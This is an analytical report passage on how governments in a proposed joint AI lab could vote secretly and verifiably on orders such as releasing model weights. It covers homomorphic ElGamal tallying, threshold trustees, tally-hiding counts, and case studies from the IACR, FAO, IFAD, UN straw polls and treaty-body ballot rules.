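This arrangement depends on an accurate count. Diplomats can watch tellers count paper ballots and see that nobody is cheating, but they can't watch a computer count. Cryptographic voting systems let everyone check the count without seeing any of the votes. *Audit-or-Cast* (2026) cites two of them, Helios and Ordinos, as evidence that this works in practice.

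### Adding votes without opening them

Before the vote, a group of trustees creates an election key. Any state can encrypt a ballot with the public half, and the trustees split the private half among themselves so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. This key is only for voting and is separate from the keys that protect the lab's weights and orders.

Each state encrypts a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, signs the encrypted ballot and posts it on a public bulletin board, from which nobody can erase anything. The board shows, for example, that Canada has voted, but not how it voted. *(Universal) Unconditional Verifiability in E-Voting without Trusted Parties* (2016) sets out a procedure in which the election authority strikes out invalid ballots, then publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. Anyone, including people who had no vote, can check that the authority struck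 out only invalid ballots and then check the proof.

The ballots can use ElGamal encryption, as TAPS does. If the private election key is *s*, the public key is *Y* = g^*s*. To cast the vote *v*, a state picks a random number *r* and posts

A = g^r and B = g^v × Y^r.

Multiplying two ballots adds the votes in their exponents. Raising a ballot to the power of 4 multiplies its vote by four, so a state with four votes gets its proper weight. All the ballots on the board can therefore be combined into one encrypted total without anyone decrypting a ballot.

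Since nobody decrypts individual ballots, a state could encrypt 5 instead of 1 and have its vote count five times. Each ballot therefore needs a zero-knowledge proof that it contains 0 or 1. If the vote is 0, *B* is the same power of *Y* as *A* is of *g*, and if the vote is 1, *B*/*g* is. The state proves the true statement with the challenge and response of a Schnorr signature, and fakes a proof of the false one by choosing the challenge first and working backwards. The two challenges must add up to a hash that the state can't control, so it can choose only one of them freely. A verifier can't tell the real proof from the fake but knows that at least one is genuine.

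The hash should also include the state's name. Otherwise Japan could copy the American ballot from the board, cast the same vote without knowing what it was, and perhaps infer it later from the total. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) gives conditions under which systems of this type keep ballots secret. Roughly, voters must be unable to turn someone else's encrypted ballot into a related one, and the proof of the count must reveal nothing except that the count is right.

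A delegate also has to trust the computer that encrypts the vote, a weakness that *Audit-or-Cast* finds in many existing systems. A common remedy is to let the delegate test the computer after it has produced an encrypted ballot. The delegate can demand to see *r* and recompute the ballot on another machine, then discard that ballot and start again. A dishonest computer cannot predict which ballots the delegate will test.

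### A weighted count with three states

Suppose the United States has four votes, Canada three and Japan two, and a proposal needs six of the nine. The trustees are officials from Switzerland, Brazil and Kenya, and any two of them can decrypt together. Using the same small numbers as before (*p* = 23 and *g* = 2), let the private election key be 7, so the public key is 2^7 mod 23 = 13. The trustees' shares are 10, 2 and 5.

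| State | Vote | Random number | Ballot (A, B) | Weight | Ballot raised to its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 2 | 4, 16 | 4 | 3, 9 |
| Canada | Yes | 5 | 9, 8 | 3 | 16, 6 |
| Japan | No | 4 | 16, 18 | 2 | 3, 2 |

Multiplying the last column gives 3 × 16 × 3 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23, and 9 × 6 × 2 = 108, which is 16 modulo 23. The pair (6, 16) is the encrypted total, and anyone who can read the bulletin board can compute it.

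To decrypt the total, the trustees need 6^7, but none of them knows the exponent 7. The Swiss trustee publishes 6^10 = 4 and the Brazilian publishes 6^2 = 13. With the multipliers 2 and 10 from Shamir's method, these combine to 4^2 × 13^10 = 3, which is 6^7. Dividing 16 by 3 modulo 23 gives 13. Since 13 is 2^7, the total is seven votes and the proposal passes.

Each trustee adds a short proof that it used its real share. The ballots, their proofs and the trustees' contributions form the public proof of the count, which any government can check on its own computers.

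The same two trustees could also decrypt just the American ballot without anyone else knowing. The election key is therefore also a tracing key. A court could order the trustees to open the ballots after an illegal release, but the trustees could also read them out of curiosity or for money. They can prevent this by destroying their shares after each count, but the members have to trust that they did.

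### Announcing only pass or fail

In the example, the total reveals how the states voted, because only the American and Canadian votes add up to seven. *Audit-or-Cast* lists leaks of full or partial tallies among the common faults of verifiable systems. A voting system is tally-hiding if it reveals only the desired final result, a definition that *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) takes from Szepieniec and Preneel. For a proposal to release a model, the desired result is only whether the proposal passed or failed.

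Ordinos works this way. The states vote much as they would in Helios, but the trustees never decrypt the total. They compute on it in encrypted form and decrypt only the answer to a question about it, such as whether it reaches a certain number.

With so few votes, a simpler method would do. The trustees make four copies of the encrypted total and subtract 6 from the first, 7 from the second, 8 from the third and 9 from the fourth. Exactly one copy now contains zero if the proposal passed, and none does if it failed. Each trustee in turn re-encrypts and shuffles the copies and multiplies their contents by secret random numbers, which leaves a zero unchanged and turns anything else into a meaningless number. Each also proves that it did this correctly. The trustees then decrypt all four copies to see whether one contains zero. Because of the shuffling, nobody can tell whether the total was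 six or nine.

A lab with 100 voting points and a two-thirds rule would need 34 copies, for the totals from 67 to 100. Forethought's plan also requires the agreement of six of the nine founders. The trustees could still quickly test all 136 acceptable combinations of point totals and founder counts. They should not test the two conditions separately, because announcing that a proposal had enough points but too few founders would reveal a lot about who opposed it.

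Hiding the total also hides the margin. If the count were published after a failed vote, the losing side would know how many more votes it had to buy. An ally could also use the count to help check whether a state had kept a private promise. The result alone can sometimes reveal how a member voted, for instance if that member's consent was required, but it reveals less than the count does.

Showing only whether a vote passed or failed deprives delegates of an informal check. If eight governments have told one another that they voted yes and the screen shows three votes in favor, they will demand a recount, but if it shows only "failed", each may suspect the others of lying. Delegates then have to rely more on the mathematical proof, which few of them can check themselves.

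*Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* describes another way to hide the tally. Each voter sends information about its ballot to several independent talliers, who compute the result jointly. The method outputs a ranking of candidates, so it suits a lab choosing a director or a site better than one approving an order.

### A lock that checks the vote

The controller in the data center can itself check the proof of the count. Its memory would hold the founders' public keys, their voting weights and the public election key. When it receives an order with the complete file of ballots and proofs, the controller checks every signature, recomputes the encrypted total, checks the trustees' proofs, and acts only if the vote passed. Every ballot must be tied to the exact text of the order, with a serial number and an expiry date, so that nobody can reuse an old majority for a new purpose.

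With such a lock, the election trustees could not fake a majority even if they all colluded, because they could not sign a ballot on Canada's behalf or prove a false total. They could still read the ballots or refuse to decrypt.

They might still leave ballots out of the file, and whether this matters depends on the voting rule. If a proposal needs two thirds of all the votes that exist, removing a vote against it doesn't help it pass. The General Assembly's rule, which ignores members that abstain, would be dangerous here. Suppose only the United States votes yes in the example. It has four of the nine votes, so the proposal fails. If someone removes Canada's ballot, the United States has four of the remaining six votes, exactly the two thirds needed to open the lock.

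Decrypting the weights is harder to arrange because a proof can't decrypt them by itself. Some person or device must hold the decryption key and release or use it only after checking the proof. The lab can give this job to named keyholders, a sealed device, or chips that run the model without ever producing a readable copy.

### An election that nobody could count

A scheme that depends on trustees can fail if one of them is careless. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose lost key share came up earlier, ran its 2025 election on Helios, with the three members of its election committee as trustees. According to the association's statement, reproduced in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*, it required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes.

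After the loss, the same requirement made it "technically impossible" to obtain or verify the result, even though all the encrypted ballots still existed. The association called a new election for 21 November to 20 December and promised written procedures for trustees, according to Rude Vulture's *A cryptography research body held an election*. The trustee responsible, Moti Yung, resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him, NDTV reported.

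If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 election fails about 14% of the time. Under the association's new 2-of-3 threshold, it fails less than 1% of the time, but two colluding trustees can now read every ballot. A lab could get more protection against both lost keys and collusion from a larger group of trustees. With a threshold of 5 of 9, the count survives the loss of four keys, and breaking secrecy takes five corrupt trustees.

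A 3-of-3 threshold has another flaw, which would matter more among governments than among cryptographers. Once two trustees have published their contributions, the third can privately compute the result before publishing its own. If it dislikes the result, it can claim to have lost its key. The association described its own case as an honest mistake, but a lab whose members distrust one another could never be sure that a key was really lost. Under a lower threshold, the remaining trustees can compute the result without the missing key.

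The association could vote again a few weeks later. A lab voting on whether to shut down a dangerous model might not have time for a second vote, and governments might come under pressure between the two votes.

### Electronic secret ballots in international bodies

The pandemic forced treaty bodies to decide how far they trusted electronic voting. The UN General Assembly kept paper ballots. Its *Procedure for holding elections by secret ballot without a plenary meeting* (2020) gave each delegation a time slot to visit the hall and vote, while tellers watched and a webcast ran. The African Development Bank re-elected its president electronically in August 2020, though he was the only candidate (The New Times, 2020).

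The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency in Rome, prepared an online secret ballot for its conference in June 2021. Some delegations insisted on voting in person. The Global Issues opinion piece *The Pandemic Should Not Leave Developing Countries Without a Voice* (2021) objected that travel restrictions burdened distant countries most. Under FAO's *Guide on the Online Voting System* (2021), delegates would receive a password by email and a four-digit code in the plenary video meeting an hour before the vote. They could change an open vote on the budget until voting closed, but they could not change a secret vote after casting it.

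In FAO's *Arrangements for the 42nd Session of the Conference*, the secretariat answered questions from the European Union by listing safeguards: encryption, a blockchain log of every action and the possibility of a recount. It would not publish the program's code, saying this would only help hackers, though auditors appointed by the customer could read it. With verifiable voting, by contrast, anyone can check a proof of the count, so governments don't have to trust the code that did the counting.

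FAO's members made the final decision on the voting method, and they elected the chairperson of the agency's council in person, in Rome and New York. For the 2023 election of the director-general, FAO's rules again required every voting member to have a delegate in the plenary hall in Rome.

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural development, is a closer comparison for a joint lab. Its members' votes depend partly on their financial contributions, and appointing its president requires two thirds of all votes. Weighted votes are hard to keep secret with paper ballots, because a ballot worth an unusual number of votes identifies the state that cast it. IFAD therefore gives each state several ballot papers in different denominations, and at least four states must receive papers of each denomination. There are 19 denominations, and in 2022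 two rounds of voting took almost nine and a half hours.

The online system described in IFAD's *Approval through vote by correspondence* (2020) would have added up encrypted votes without decrypting any of them, as in the example above. Each voter would receive a numerical code and could check a list for it to confirm that the vote had counted. IFAD conceded that complete security was practically impossible and that, because it had no experts of its own, it would have to trust the vendor, Minsait, which also supplied FAO's system. IFAD trained the representatives to use the system, but the members reappointed the president by acclamation in 2021 and never used it. They went back to paper in 2022.

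IFAD's *Report of the Governing Council Bureau on the review of the process* (2024) includes a survey of 18 international institutions. Two lenders had elected their heads electronically because of the pandemic. One said the people who handle its ballots can identify voters by their voting power, so secrecy there depends on a duty of confidentiality. A UN agency that owns an electronic system said it still elects its head on paper to guarantee anonymity.

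IFAD has since returned to the idea with a more cautious proposal, a system that has no connection to the internet (IFAD, 2026). Each representative takes a token to a booth, votes on a touch screen and gets a printed code, which can confirm that the system recorded the vote but doesn't show whom it was for. The tellers, usually one from each of IFAD's three lists of members, receive parts of a secret key divided by Shamir's method, and the count begins when they enter the parts together. IFAD's *Resolutions adopted by the Governing Council at its forty-ninth session* (2026) allows the system to be used for the appointment of the next president in February 2027, "if required", and for later secret ballots.

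A joint lab could copy much of this. States cast weighted votes, and people from different blocs must cooperate to unlock the result. A booth also helps with receipt-freeness, because a delegate has less proof of their vote to sell if the machine chooses the random number and never shows it. But the 2026 proposal includes no public proof that a government could check at home. If the count needs every teller's part of the key, IFAD has also chosen the same threshold that the cryptographers used when their vote failed, although tellers in the same building can repeat a vote within hours.

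These bodies' caution also counts as evidence. They were electing officials, whose terms end after a few years, and several still preferred paper. A lab would be asking governments to trust a similar system with irreversible decisions.

### Giving up the power to block

Founders that hand over their key shares lose the power to block an action directly. Under the 6-of-9 rule, any four founders can keep the weights encrypted by doing nothing, even if the vote was rigged, the lab's staff are corrupt and an ally is threatening them. If trustees hold the keys, four founders can still vote no, but they have to rely on others to respect the result. Moving the founders' parts of the weights to a few officials would also weaken the safeguard in Forethought's plan against an American seizure. Governments that regard the model as vital to their security may refuse the arrangement for this reason alone.

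Supporters of the separation would choose keyholders whose governments distrust one another. Suppose there are nine keyholders, with three appointed by the United States, three by the other founders, and three by countries outside the project. With a threshold of seven, every authorization needs someone from each group, but any group could block a decision that had passed by withholding its three key shares. A threshold of five removes that veto by letting any two groups act without the third. The lab must make this choice, but it can do so once, in public, before anyone knows which decisions will be at stake.

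A lock that checks the proof itself restores some of the protection the founders lost. Even if all nine keyholders conspired, the controller would reject their request without proof of a valid majority. This protection depends on the security of the building and the software. Anyone who can update the controller's program can change the rule it applies, so updates should require the founders' own signatures. For decryption, one necessary share has to stay inside the lock.

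The lab can also limit the keyholders to carrying out a proven result, with no right to judge it, much as a court clerk enters a judgment. They would sign with accountable signatures, so the lab could identify and dismiss anyone who refused a valid result or acted without one. This puts the risk on individuals, who are easier to threaten or arrest than governments. It also does little for the victims of a harmful release, who would know which officials had signed after a valid vote but not which states had voted for it.

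| Group | If enough of them conspire | If too many are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Election trustees | They can read every state's vote | Nobody learns the result |
| Keyholders | They can act without a vote, unless the lock checks the proof | Nobody carries out the result |
| People who control the lock | They can bypass or change the rule | The lab cannot act |

The founders could keep their key shares as a last safeguard and use them only to confirm that a vote took place. A secret vote can block an action only if the count and the lock work. Keeping the shares would restore the founders' power to block one even if the count or the lock failed, but a founder that withheld its confirmation would be identifiable again, just when it most wanted secrecy.

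The election trustees remain the hardest group to supervise because, although a false count would fail the public check, two or more trustees could read the ballots together without leaving a trace. The lab should therefore never let the same people hold both the election key and the keys to the weights, since they could then trade knowledge of the votes for help with an illegal release. The bulletin board is also a permanent public archive of encrypted votes, and its ElGamal ballots are as exposed to future quantum computers as archived TAPS orders are. Governments that need lasting secrecy should insist on quantum-resistant encryption or share the board only among themselves.

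## Whether a small body with weighted votes and vetoes can keep votes secret

An observer may be able to work out how Canada voted without breaking any encryption, because everyone knows who the nine founders are and how many of them must agree, and their governments talk to reporters. If that information already reveals the votes, the lab's choice of signature hardly matters, and supporters of named signatures could say that their opponents are going to great trouble over a secret that doesn't exist. How far they are right depends mostly on the voting rule.

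### Counting the possible quorums

Suppose that exactly six of the nine founders are willing to authorize an order, that their signature reveals nothing about who signed, and that the combiner keeps no records. There are (9 × 8 × 7) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 84 ways to choose the three founders that stay out, and therefore 84 possible quorums. Cryptographers measure this kind of uncertainty in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. The 84 possibilities amount to about 6.4 bits, less than half the 13.3 bits of a four-digit PIN.

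Trying every possible set of signers, as a thief might try every PIN, doesn't reveal who produced a hidden signature, because nothing confirms a correct guess. Even 84 possible sets could therefore in principle protect the signers forever. But other facts rule some sets out, and with only 84 to start with, it doesn't take many such facts to identify the signers.

Founders have an advantage over outsiders in working out who signed, because each knows whether it signed. If a founder signed using a scheme that hides the other participants from it, it knows that its five partners are among the other eight, which leaves 56 possible quorums. A founder that didn't sign knows that six of the other eight did, which leaves 28. Public refusals reduce the number of possible quorums for everyone.

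| Founders known to have refused | Quorums left for an outsider | Quorums left for a signer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 56 |
| One | 28 | 21 |
| Two | 7 | 6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

Three governments that announce their refusals to get credit for resisting can therefore reveal that six others signed, even if those six say nothing. Announcing a signature reveals less. If one founder says it signed, an outsider is left with 56 possible quorums, and after three such announcements there are still 20. All six signers would have to announce that they signed to reveal as much as three refusals do.

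These numbers assume that the refusals are true and, as before, that no more than six founders were willing to sign.

### Blocs, forecasts and repeated votes

The count of 84 also overstates the secrecy because some quorums are more likely than others. Five of the founders in Forethought's plan (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. If those five always acted together, the other four could not reach the threshold without them, so all five would be in every quorum. The sixth share would come from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany, so only four quorums would be possible.

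A smaller bloc has a similar problem. Any four founders that always act together must be part of every authorization, because the other five are one short of a quorum. A bloc of three belongs to 20 of the 21 possible quorums.

Less consistent voting habits also reduce secrecy. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure which six founders signed and considers the other 83 quorums equally likely. The remaining uncertainty is about 1.1 bits instead of 6.4, slightly more than that of a coin toss, even though the analyst has ruled out no quorum.

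If governments vote consistently, repeated votes let an observer narrow down the signers further. The observer needs only the results and some idea of whose equipment was working. Suppose the lab renews an operating order every month and the same six founders always sign. If the order passes in March while Germany's key device is out of service, Germany isn't one of the six. If it passes in April while Japan's device is out, Japan isn't either. Each breakdown reveals as much as a public refusal would. If the order instead fails while Canada's device is broken and passes after the repair, Canada was probably one of the six.

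Amendments can be just as revealing. If a proposal to release a model fails in May and passes in June with a new clause that only South Korea had asked for, observers will infer that South Korea voted against the first version.

### What the voting weights give away

This report has so far treated the founders' votes as equal, but in Forethought's plan the United States has 52% of the votes. The consequences for secrecy described here are deductions from the published voting rule, not part of the plan.

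The United States can win any simple-majority vote alone, and the other members, with at most 48% of the votes, can't win one without it. Anyone who knows the outcome therefore knows that the United States voted yes if the proposal passed, and voted no or abstained if it failed. Cryptography can't hide this unless the lab also hides the outcome.

The other eight founders' votes can't change the result, so no one can infer those votes from it. A good secret ballot would keep their votes completely secret, but only on questions where those votes had no effect.

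The other members' 48% is also less than the two thirds needed for a major decision, so any major decision that passes shows that the United States voted yes. A proposal that fails doesn't show that it voted no, because too few of the other founders may have supported it. Under Forethought's draft treaty, major decisions include whether to exclude a would-be member and whether a country is in good standing. A country found not to be in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the members, and it would know that the United States had voted against it even if the ballot was secret.

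The votes of America's allies could also be exposed. If all the equity carries votes, the nine founders together hold 67 of 100 points, and a major decision needs just under 66.7. If a decision passed without support from any other member, every founder with more than a third of a point must have voted yes. The plan doesn't divide the allies' 15 points among them, but an equal split would give each nearly 1.9, and the result would then reveal how all nine founders voted. Support from other members would make this less certain. If they contributed ten points, the points threshold would be easier to meet than the requirement that six founders agree, and nobody could tell from the result which of the eight allies had voted yes.

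The same reasoning applies to any weighted body. Suppose a proposal needs a fraction *t* of all the votes and one state holds a fraction *w*. If *w* is greater than 1 − *t*, the state has a veto because the others can't reach *t* without it, so every success reveals that it voted yes. If *w* is at least *t*, the state can pass proposals alone, so every failure reveals that it didn't vote yes. The United States could keep its support for major decisions secret only if it held no more than a third of the votes, and it would then lose the power to block those decisions alone.

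A successful proposal would reveal slightly less if the lab copied the General Assembly and ignored members that abstain. The United States could then abstain and let the others decide, so the proposal's success would show only that the United States had not voted against it.

A lab could also build a veto into the keys by requiring one founder's share for every authorization. If the controller required the American share and any five others, each valid signature would prove that someone had used the American share, and the number of possible quorums would fall from 84 to 56. Requiring the British share as well would reduce it to 35. With nine equal shares, a signature reveals less about the United States than a successful major vote does, because some quorums don't include the American share.

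### The choice of a Secretary-General in 2026

The Security Council's search for the next UN Secretary-General is a test of secrecy in a small body with vetoes. Five of the Council's 15 members are permanent (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France). *UN Security Council Straw Polls Narrow Secretary-General Race* (Kanth, 2026) lists the other ten, which include Denmark, Pakistan and Panama. To win the Council's recommendation, a candidate needs nine votes and no opposition from a permanent member.

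The Council looks for such a candidate through straw polls, which are informal, non-binding secret ballots. Each member receives one paper per candidate and marks it "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work, describes the precautions for 2026 in *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026). No UN staff attend, nobody keeps an official record of the results, and the Council's president shreds the ballots afterwards. Denmark, Greece and Latvia wanted to publish the results, but several other members objected. The president therefore tells the press only that a poll has taken place.

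The results of the first poll, on 30 July, leaked online anyway, as they had in 2016, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *UN Security Council conducts first straw poll*. The group, which campaigns for a more open selection, has also published later tallies. The leak was predictable, because up to 48 people could hear the count and any one of them could pass it on. Each delegation could send its ambassador and two others, with extra places for the president and the two tellers.

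In the first five polls all the ballots looked alike, so the results did not show whether a candidate's opponents included a permanent member, whose veto can defeat even a candidate with 14 supporters. On 16 October the Council gave its permanent members red ballots. Two diplomats then leaked that each of the three leading candidates had received two red "discourage" votes, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). The diplomats did not say which two permanent members had cast them. Five members can form ten pairs, so a candidate who wanted to win over her opponents had ten possibilities to consider.

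Two weeks later the Council went back to identical ballots because Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had joined the race, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The Council was using colored ballots again by 20 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who had led most of the polls, received ten votes in favor and four against, two of them from permanent members. Three diplomats gave these figures to Reuters, and The Straits Times published the story as *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). It was still unclear how each member had voted.

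The tenth poll, on 30 November, also used red ballots and produced no winner. Grynspan received 11 votes in favor and four against, again including two from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). By 4 December the Council had not recommended anyone, and António Guterres was due to leave office at the end of the month.

### What the red ballots revealed

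Without colored ballots, Grynspan's four opponents in the tenth poll could have been any of 1,365 groups of four among the 15 members. The colors showed that two were permanent members and two were elected, which cut the number to 450 (10 possible permanent pairs times 45 elected pairs). That still left outsiders with a lot of uncertainty, but permanent members had much less about each other. A permanent member that opposed her knew that exactly one of the other four had too. One that did not oppose her had six possible pairs to consider, and if it trusted two other permanent members that denied opposing her, it could name both permanent opponents.

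Comparing polls can also reveal that members changed their votes. Three permanent members discouraged Nusseibeh on 20 November, but only one did on 30 November, so at least two of the five had changed their ballots within ten days. Anyone who knew which governments the Emirates had been lobbying could make a good guess at which ones had changed.

Observers can also infer something about individual votes by adding up the tallies across candidates. Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) reports that at least two permanent members opposed each of the eight candidates in the ninth poll. The five permanent members therefore cast at least 16 red "discourage" votes, so at least one of them must have opposed four or more candidates. ABC News reported that American officials had made clear in October that none of the candidates at the time was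 ideal for the Trump administration, so many observers would suspect the United States. But the officials had not ruled out supporting one of them, and the tallies would look the same if Russia or China had cast the most "discourage" votes.

In 2006, members of the UN Security Council marked all the candidates on a single ballot paper. By 2016 each candidate had a separate paper, so that the pattern of choices on a ballot would not reveal who had cast it, as Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026) describes. The members also used identical pens and folded every paper three times. With eight candidates and three options for each, a combined ballot can be filled in 6,561 ways, enough for each of the 15 members to have a recognizable pattern or even agree on one with a buyer in advance. A joint lab that votes on several proposals in one sitting should likewise make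 sure that nobody can link a state's anonymous votes to one another.

Such precautions cannot keep votes secret when the result is lopsided. In the last poll of 2006, Ban Ki-moon received 14 votes in favor and one "no opinion", which came from an elected member, so everyone who saw the tally knew that all five permanent members had supported him. The final poll of 1996 was unanimous for Kofi Annan, so the tally revealed every member's vote. Among nine founders, an announced vote of 5 to 4 leaves 126 possible sets of supporters, 8 to 1 leaves nine, and 9 to 0 leaves one. Announcing only whether a proposal passed would avoid this particular leak.

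In other cases diplomats worked out, or thought they had, who was blocking a candidate. One permanent member opposed Annan in round after round in 1996, and most observers believed it was France, though they could not have learned this from the color-coded ballots alone. Such beliefs may be wrong. Security Council Report attributes the vetoes that stopped Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania in 1981 to the United States but notes that France might have cast some of them. Because the ballots were secret, that doubt has lasted for decades, but it did little to protect the United States from blame.

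Both sides can find support in the 2026 polls. Confidentiality failed wherever it depended on dozens of diplomats keeping quiet. However, the leaks that news agencies reported contained totals and colors, not a list of who had voted for whom. Nobody in the room had such a list, since each delegation knew only its own ballots. A combiner does know who formed a quorum, and that information could leak as the totals did, so a lab whose staff can see the names should expect them to leak.

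### Public statements and silence

Governments often give up their secrecy voluntarily. Some want credit at home, as the Greek prime minister did after the NATO summit in Bucharest. Others want something in return for their consent. To bargain for it, they have to let the other members know that they object, and a veto is most useful to them when those members also know what would lift it. After the October poll, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told reporters that the UN needed a leader who would return it to peace and security, and other officials said that the US position on the candidates would become clear within days.

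Once some states reveal their votes, the silence of the others becomes evidence of how they voted. Suppose the public knows only that six of nine founders signed an order. Each founder then has a one-in-three chance of having stayed out. If signers announce their support four times out of five and founders that stayed out say nothing, the chance that a silent founder stayed out rises to five in seven, about 71%. A signer that had planned to keep quiet therefore has a reason to speak, and each new announcement makes the remaining silence stronger evidence of refusal. Economists call this process unraveling. After a disaster it can run the other way, when founders that refused to sign hurry to say so and everyone assumes that the silent ones signed.

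The founders could try to prevent this by agreeing never to comment on their votes. Such a rule works only if every government follows it, including after elections that bring the opposition to power, when a new minister may be happy to reveal what the previous one approved. The Council's members made a similar agreement in 2016 not to release poll results, but the results leaked quickly. A government may, however, guard its own vote more carefully than a total that embarrasses no particular government.

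Statements are less informative if nobody can check them. Grynspan received only 11 votes in the tenth poll, so if 12 ambassadors told her that they had supported her, at least one was lying, but she couldn't know which. A state that fears its allies can therefore tell them what they want to hear. Under a receipt-free secret ballot, allies learn little from a state's announcement and even less from its silence. Hidden threshold signatures offer weaker protection, since an ally can demand to see a founder's contribution and treat a refusal as evidence of what the founder did.

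### Testing a voting rule in advance

The founders can find out how much secrecy a voting rule allows before they adopt it. They can list every possible combination of votes and keep those that would produce a given result. If a state votes the same way in all the remaining combinations, announcing the result exposes its vote, and no ballot or signature method can hide it. With nine founders that can vote yes, vote no or abstain, there are 19,683 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

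The table does this for a simpler case, in which all votes are yes or no and the lab announces only whether the proposal passed. Before the announcement, an observer considers all 512 combinations of votes equally likely. Each cell shows the chance that the founder voted yes, given the announcement. The weighted rules assume that only the founders' equity carries votes.

| Voting rule | United States, if passed | United States, if failed | Canada, if passed | Canada, if failed |
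|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of nine founders, with equal votes | 72% | 43% | 72% | 43% |
| Simple majority of weighted votes | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two thirds of weighted votes and six founders | 100% | 39% | 69% | 46% |

Under equal votes, every founder keeps a fair amount of secrecy, since a 72% probability suggests how a founder voted but doesn't reveal it. Under Forethought's rule for major decisions, Canada has about as much secrecy as it would with equal votes, while the United States has none when a proposal passes. For the eight founders other than the United States, the calculation gives only an upper limit on secrecy, because real observers know more than the voting rule.

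The lab could run a trial to find out how much more. The General Assembly's records show how each of these nine governments voted on thousands of resolutions. Analysts who had not seen those votes could be given a resolution's text, whether it would have passed under the lab's rule, and that week's news, then guess how each government voted. If they were nearly always right, encryption would add little secrecy. The trial would be imperfect because governments may vote differently in secret than in public, and few Assembly resolutions resemble an order to release a model.

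The average score would also be misleading. Canada mainly needs secrecy when it breaks with the United States, and an analyst who relies on the usual alliances will guess wrong in exactly those cases. The lab should therefore score the analysts separately on votes in which a government broke with its usual partners. If they failed to predict most of these, a hidden vote would still protect a founder when it needed secrecy, even though its other votes were predictable.

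## Whether open voting exposes states to pressure

A secret vote protects Canada only if someone would otherwise have punished or bribed it for its vote. Governments have argued for decades about how often that happens, and treaty bodies have adopted very different rules.

### Who can demand a secret ballot

Treaty bodies usually elect officials by secret ballot and vote openly on other matters unless enough members ask for secrecy. The number required ranges from one member to a majority. The secretariat of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, compared several environmental treaties in a comment printed with CITES's *Proposal to improve transparency of voting* (2013). Under the biodiversity convention, the climate convention and the Stockholm Convention on toxic pollutants, any party can demand a secret ballot on any question. The conventions on migratory species and on wetlands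 require a simple majority. The European Union, which submitted the proposal, added that the International Whaling Commission and the Bern Convention on European wildlife allow secret ballots only for elections and the choice of venues.

A party to CITES that wants a secret ballot needs ten others to second its request. Under the 2022 CITES rules, secret ballots are supposed to be unusual, and after any electronic vote that isn't secret, a screen in the hall shows how each party voted.

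Two members of UNESCO's committee on intangible heritage can demand a secret ballot, according to rules that China Daily (2014) reproduced. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee, a separate body, also votes in secret on matters of substance, as it did in 2021 when it removed Liverpool's waterfront from the World Heritage List.

The World Health Assembly, where members of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, may vote secretly on any matter except the budget if a majority agrees. Under the rules in WHO's *Basic Documents*, members make this decision by a show of hands, and once they choose a secret ballot, nobody can insist on a recorded vote. The conference of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) can also choose a secret ballot on any matter, according to FAO's *Guide on Conduct of Plenary Meetings* (2001).

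| Body | Who can obtain a secret ballot outside elections |
|---|---|
| Biodiversity, climate and Stockholm conventions | Any one party |
| UNESCO's intangible heritage committee | Any two members |
| CITES | One party with ten seconders |
| World Health Assembly | A majority, but never on the budget |
| Migratory species and wetlands conventions | A majority |
| FAO conference | The conference, by its own decision |
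| International Whaling Commission, Bern Convention | Nobody, except to choose a venue |

The World Health Assembly's budget rule is the only one here that applies to a specific subject. WHO's rules give no reason for it, but a budget commits every member to pay, and a government that has to defend the cost at home may want to know who voted for it. FAO's practice is similar. It normally takes a roll-call vote when a decision needs a two-thirds majority, as the budget does, although the conference can override this. But it always votes on admitting new members by secret ballot, perhaps because a state that joins will have to work with those that voted against it.

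The most permissive rule has been used least in the climate convention, whose parties never agreed on a voting majority and decide by consensus instead. Elsewhere, states that want a secret vote have to request one, and the request may reveal how they intend to vote.

### Whaling

In 2004 Japan, which wanted to end an 18-year-old ban on commercial whaling, asked the Whaling Commission to extend secret ballots to other decisions. The members voted the motion down. Opponents said secrecy would let governments condemn whaling in public while making backroom deals to allow it, according to The Irish Times' *Japan loses first round in battle to bring back whaling*. AP reported that environmentalists also accused Japan of using development aid to bring friendly countries into the commission, which Japan denied.

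Japan tried again in 2005 and lost by 30 votes to 27. The Irish Times' *Pro-whaling nations suffer early vote defeat* reported that African and Caribbean members mostly supported the motion and said they wanted protection from conservation groups and anti-whaling governments. In 2006 the motion failed by 33 votes to 30 with one abstention, according to Reuters' *Japan loses second key vote at global whaling group* (2006).

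Both sides agreed that small states were under pressure but disagreed about where it came from. Open voting would have helped Japan check how any states it had paid voted, and would have helped any conservationists threatening boycotts choose which states to target.

Whatever pressure they faced, most of Japan's supporters still voted with it openly. In 2006, thirty governments voted openly for secret ballots, and two days later the commission adopted, by an open vote of 33 to 32, a declaration that the whaling ban was no longer necessary. Open voting may still have deterred a few other governments, and the commission was so evenly divided that a few votes would have been enough to change results.

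### Ivory, fish and timber

CITES has changed its rule on secret ballots twice, which makes it the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of open voting. *History of Secret Ballots and CITES*, by SSN, a network of conservation groups that follows the treaty, counts the secret ballots at each conference.

| Conferences | Rule | Secret ballots | Average per conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1985 (five) | Any party could ask | 7 | 1.4 |
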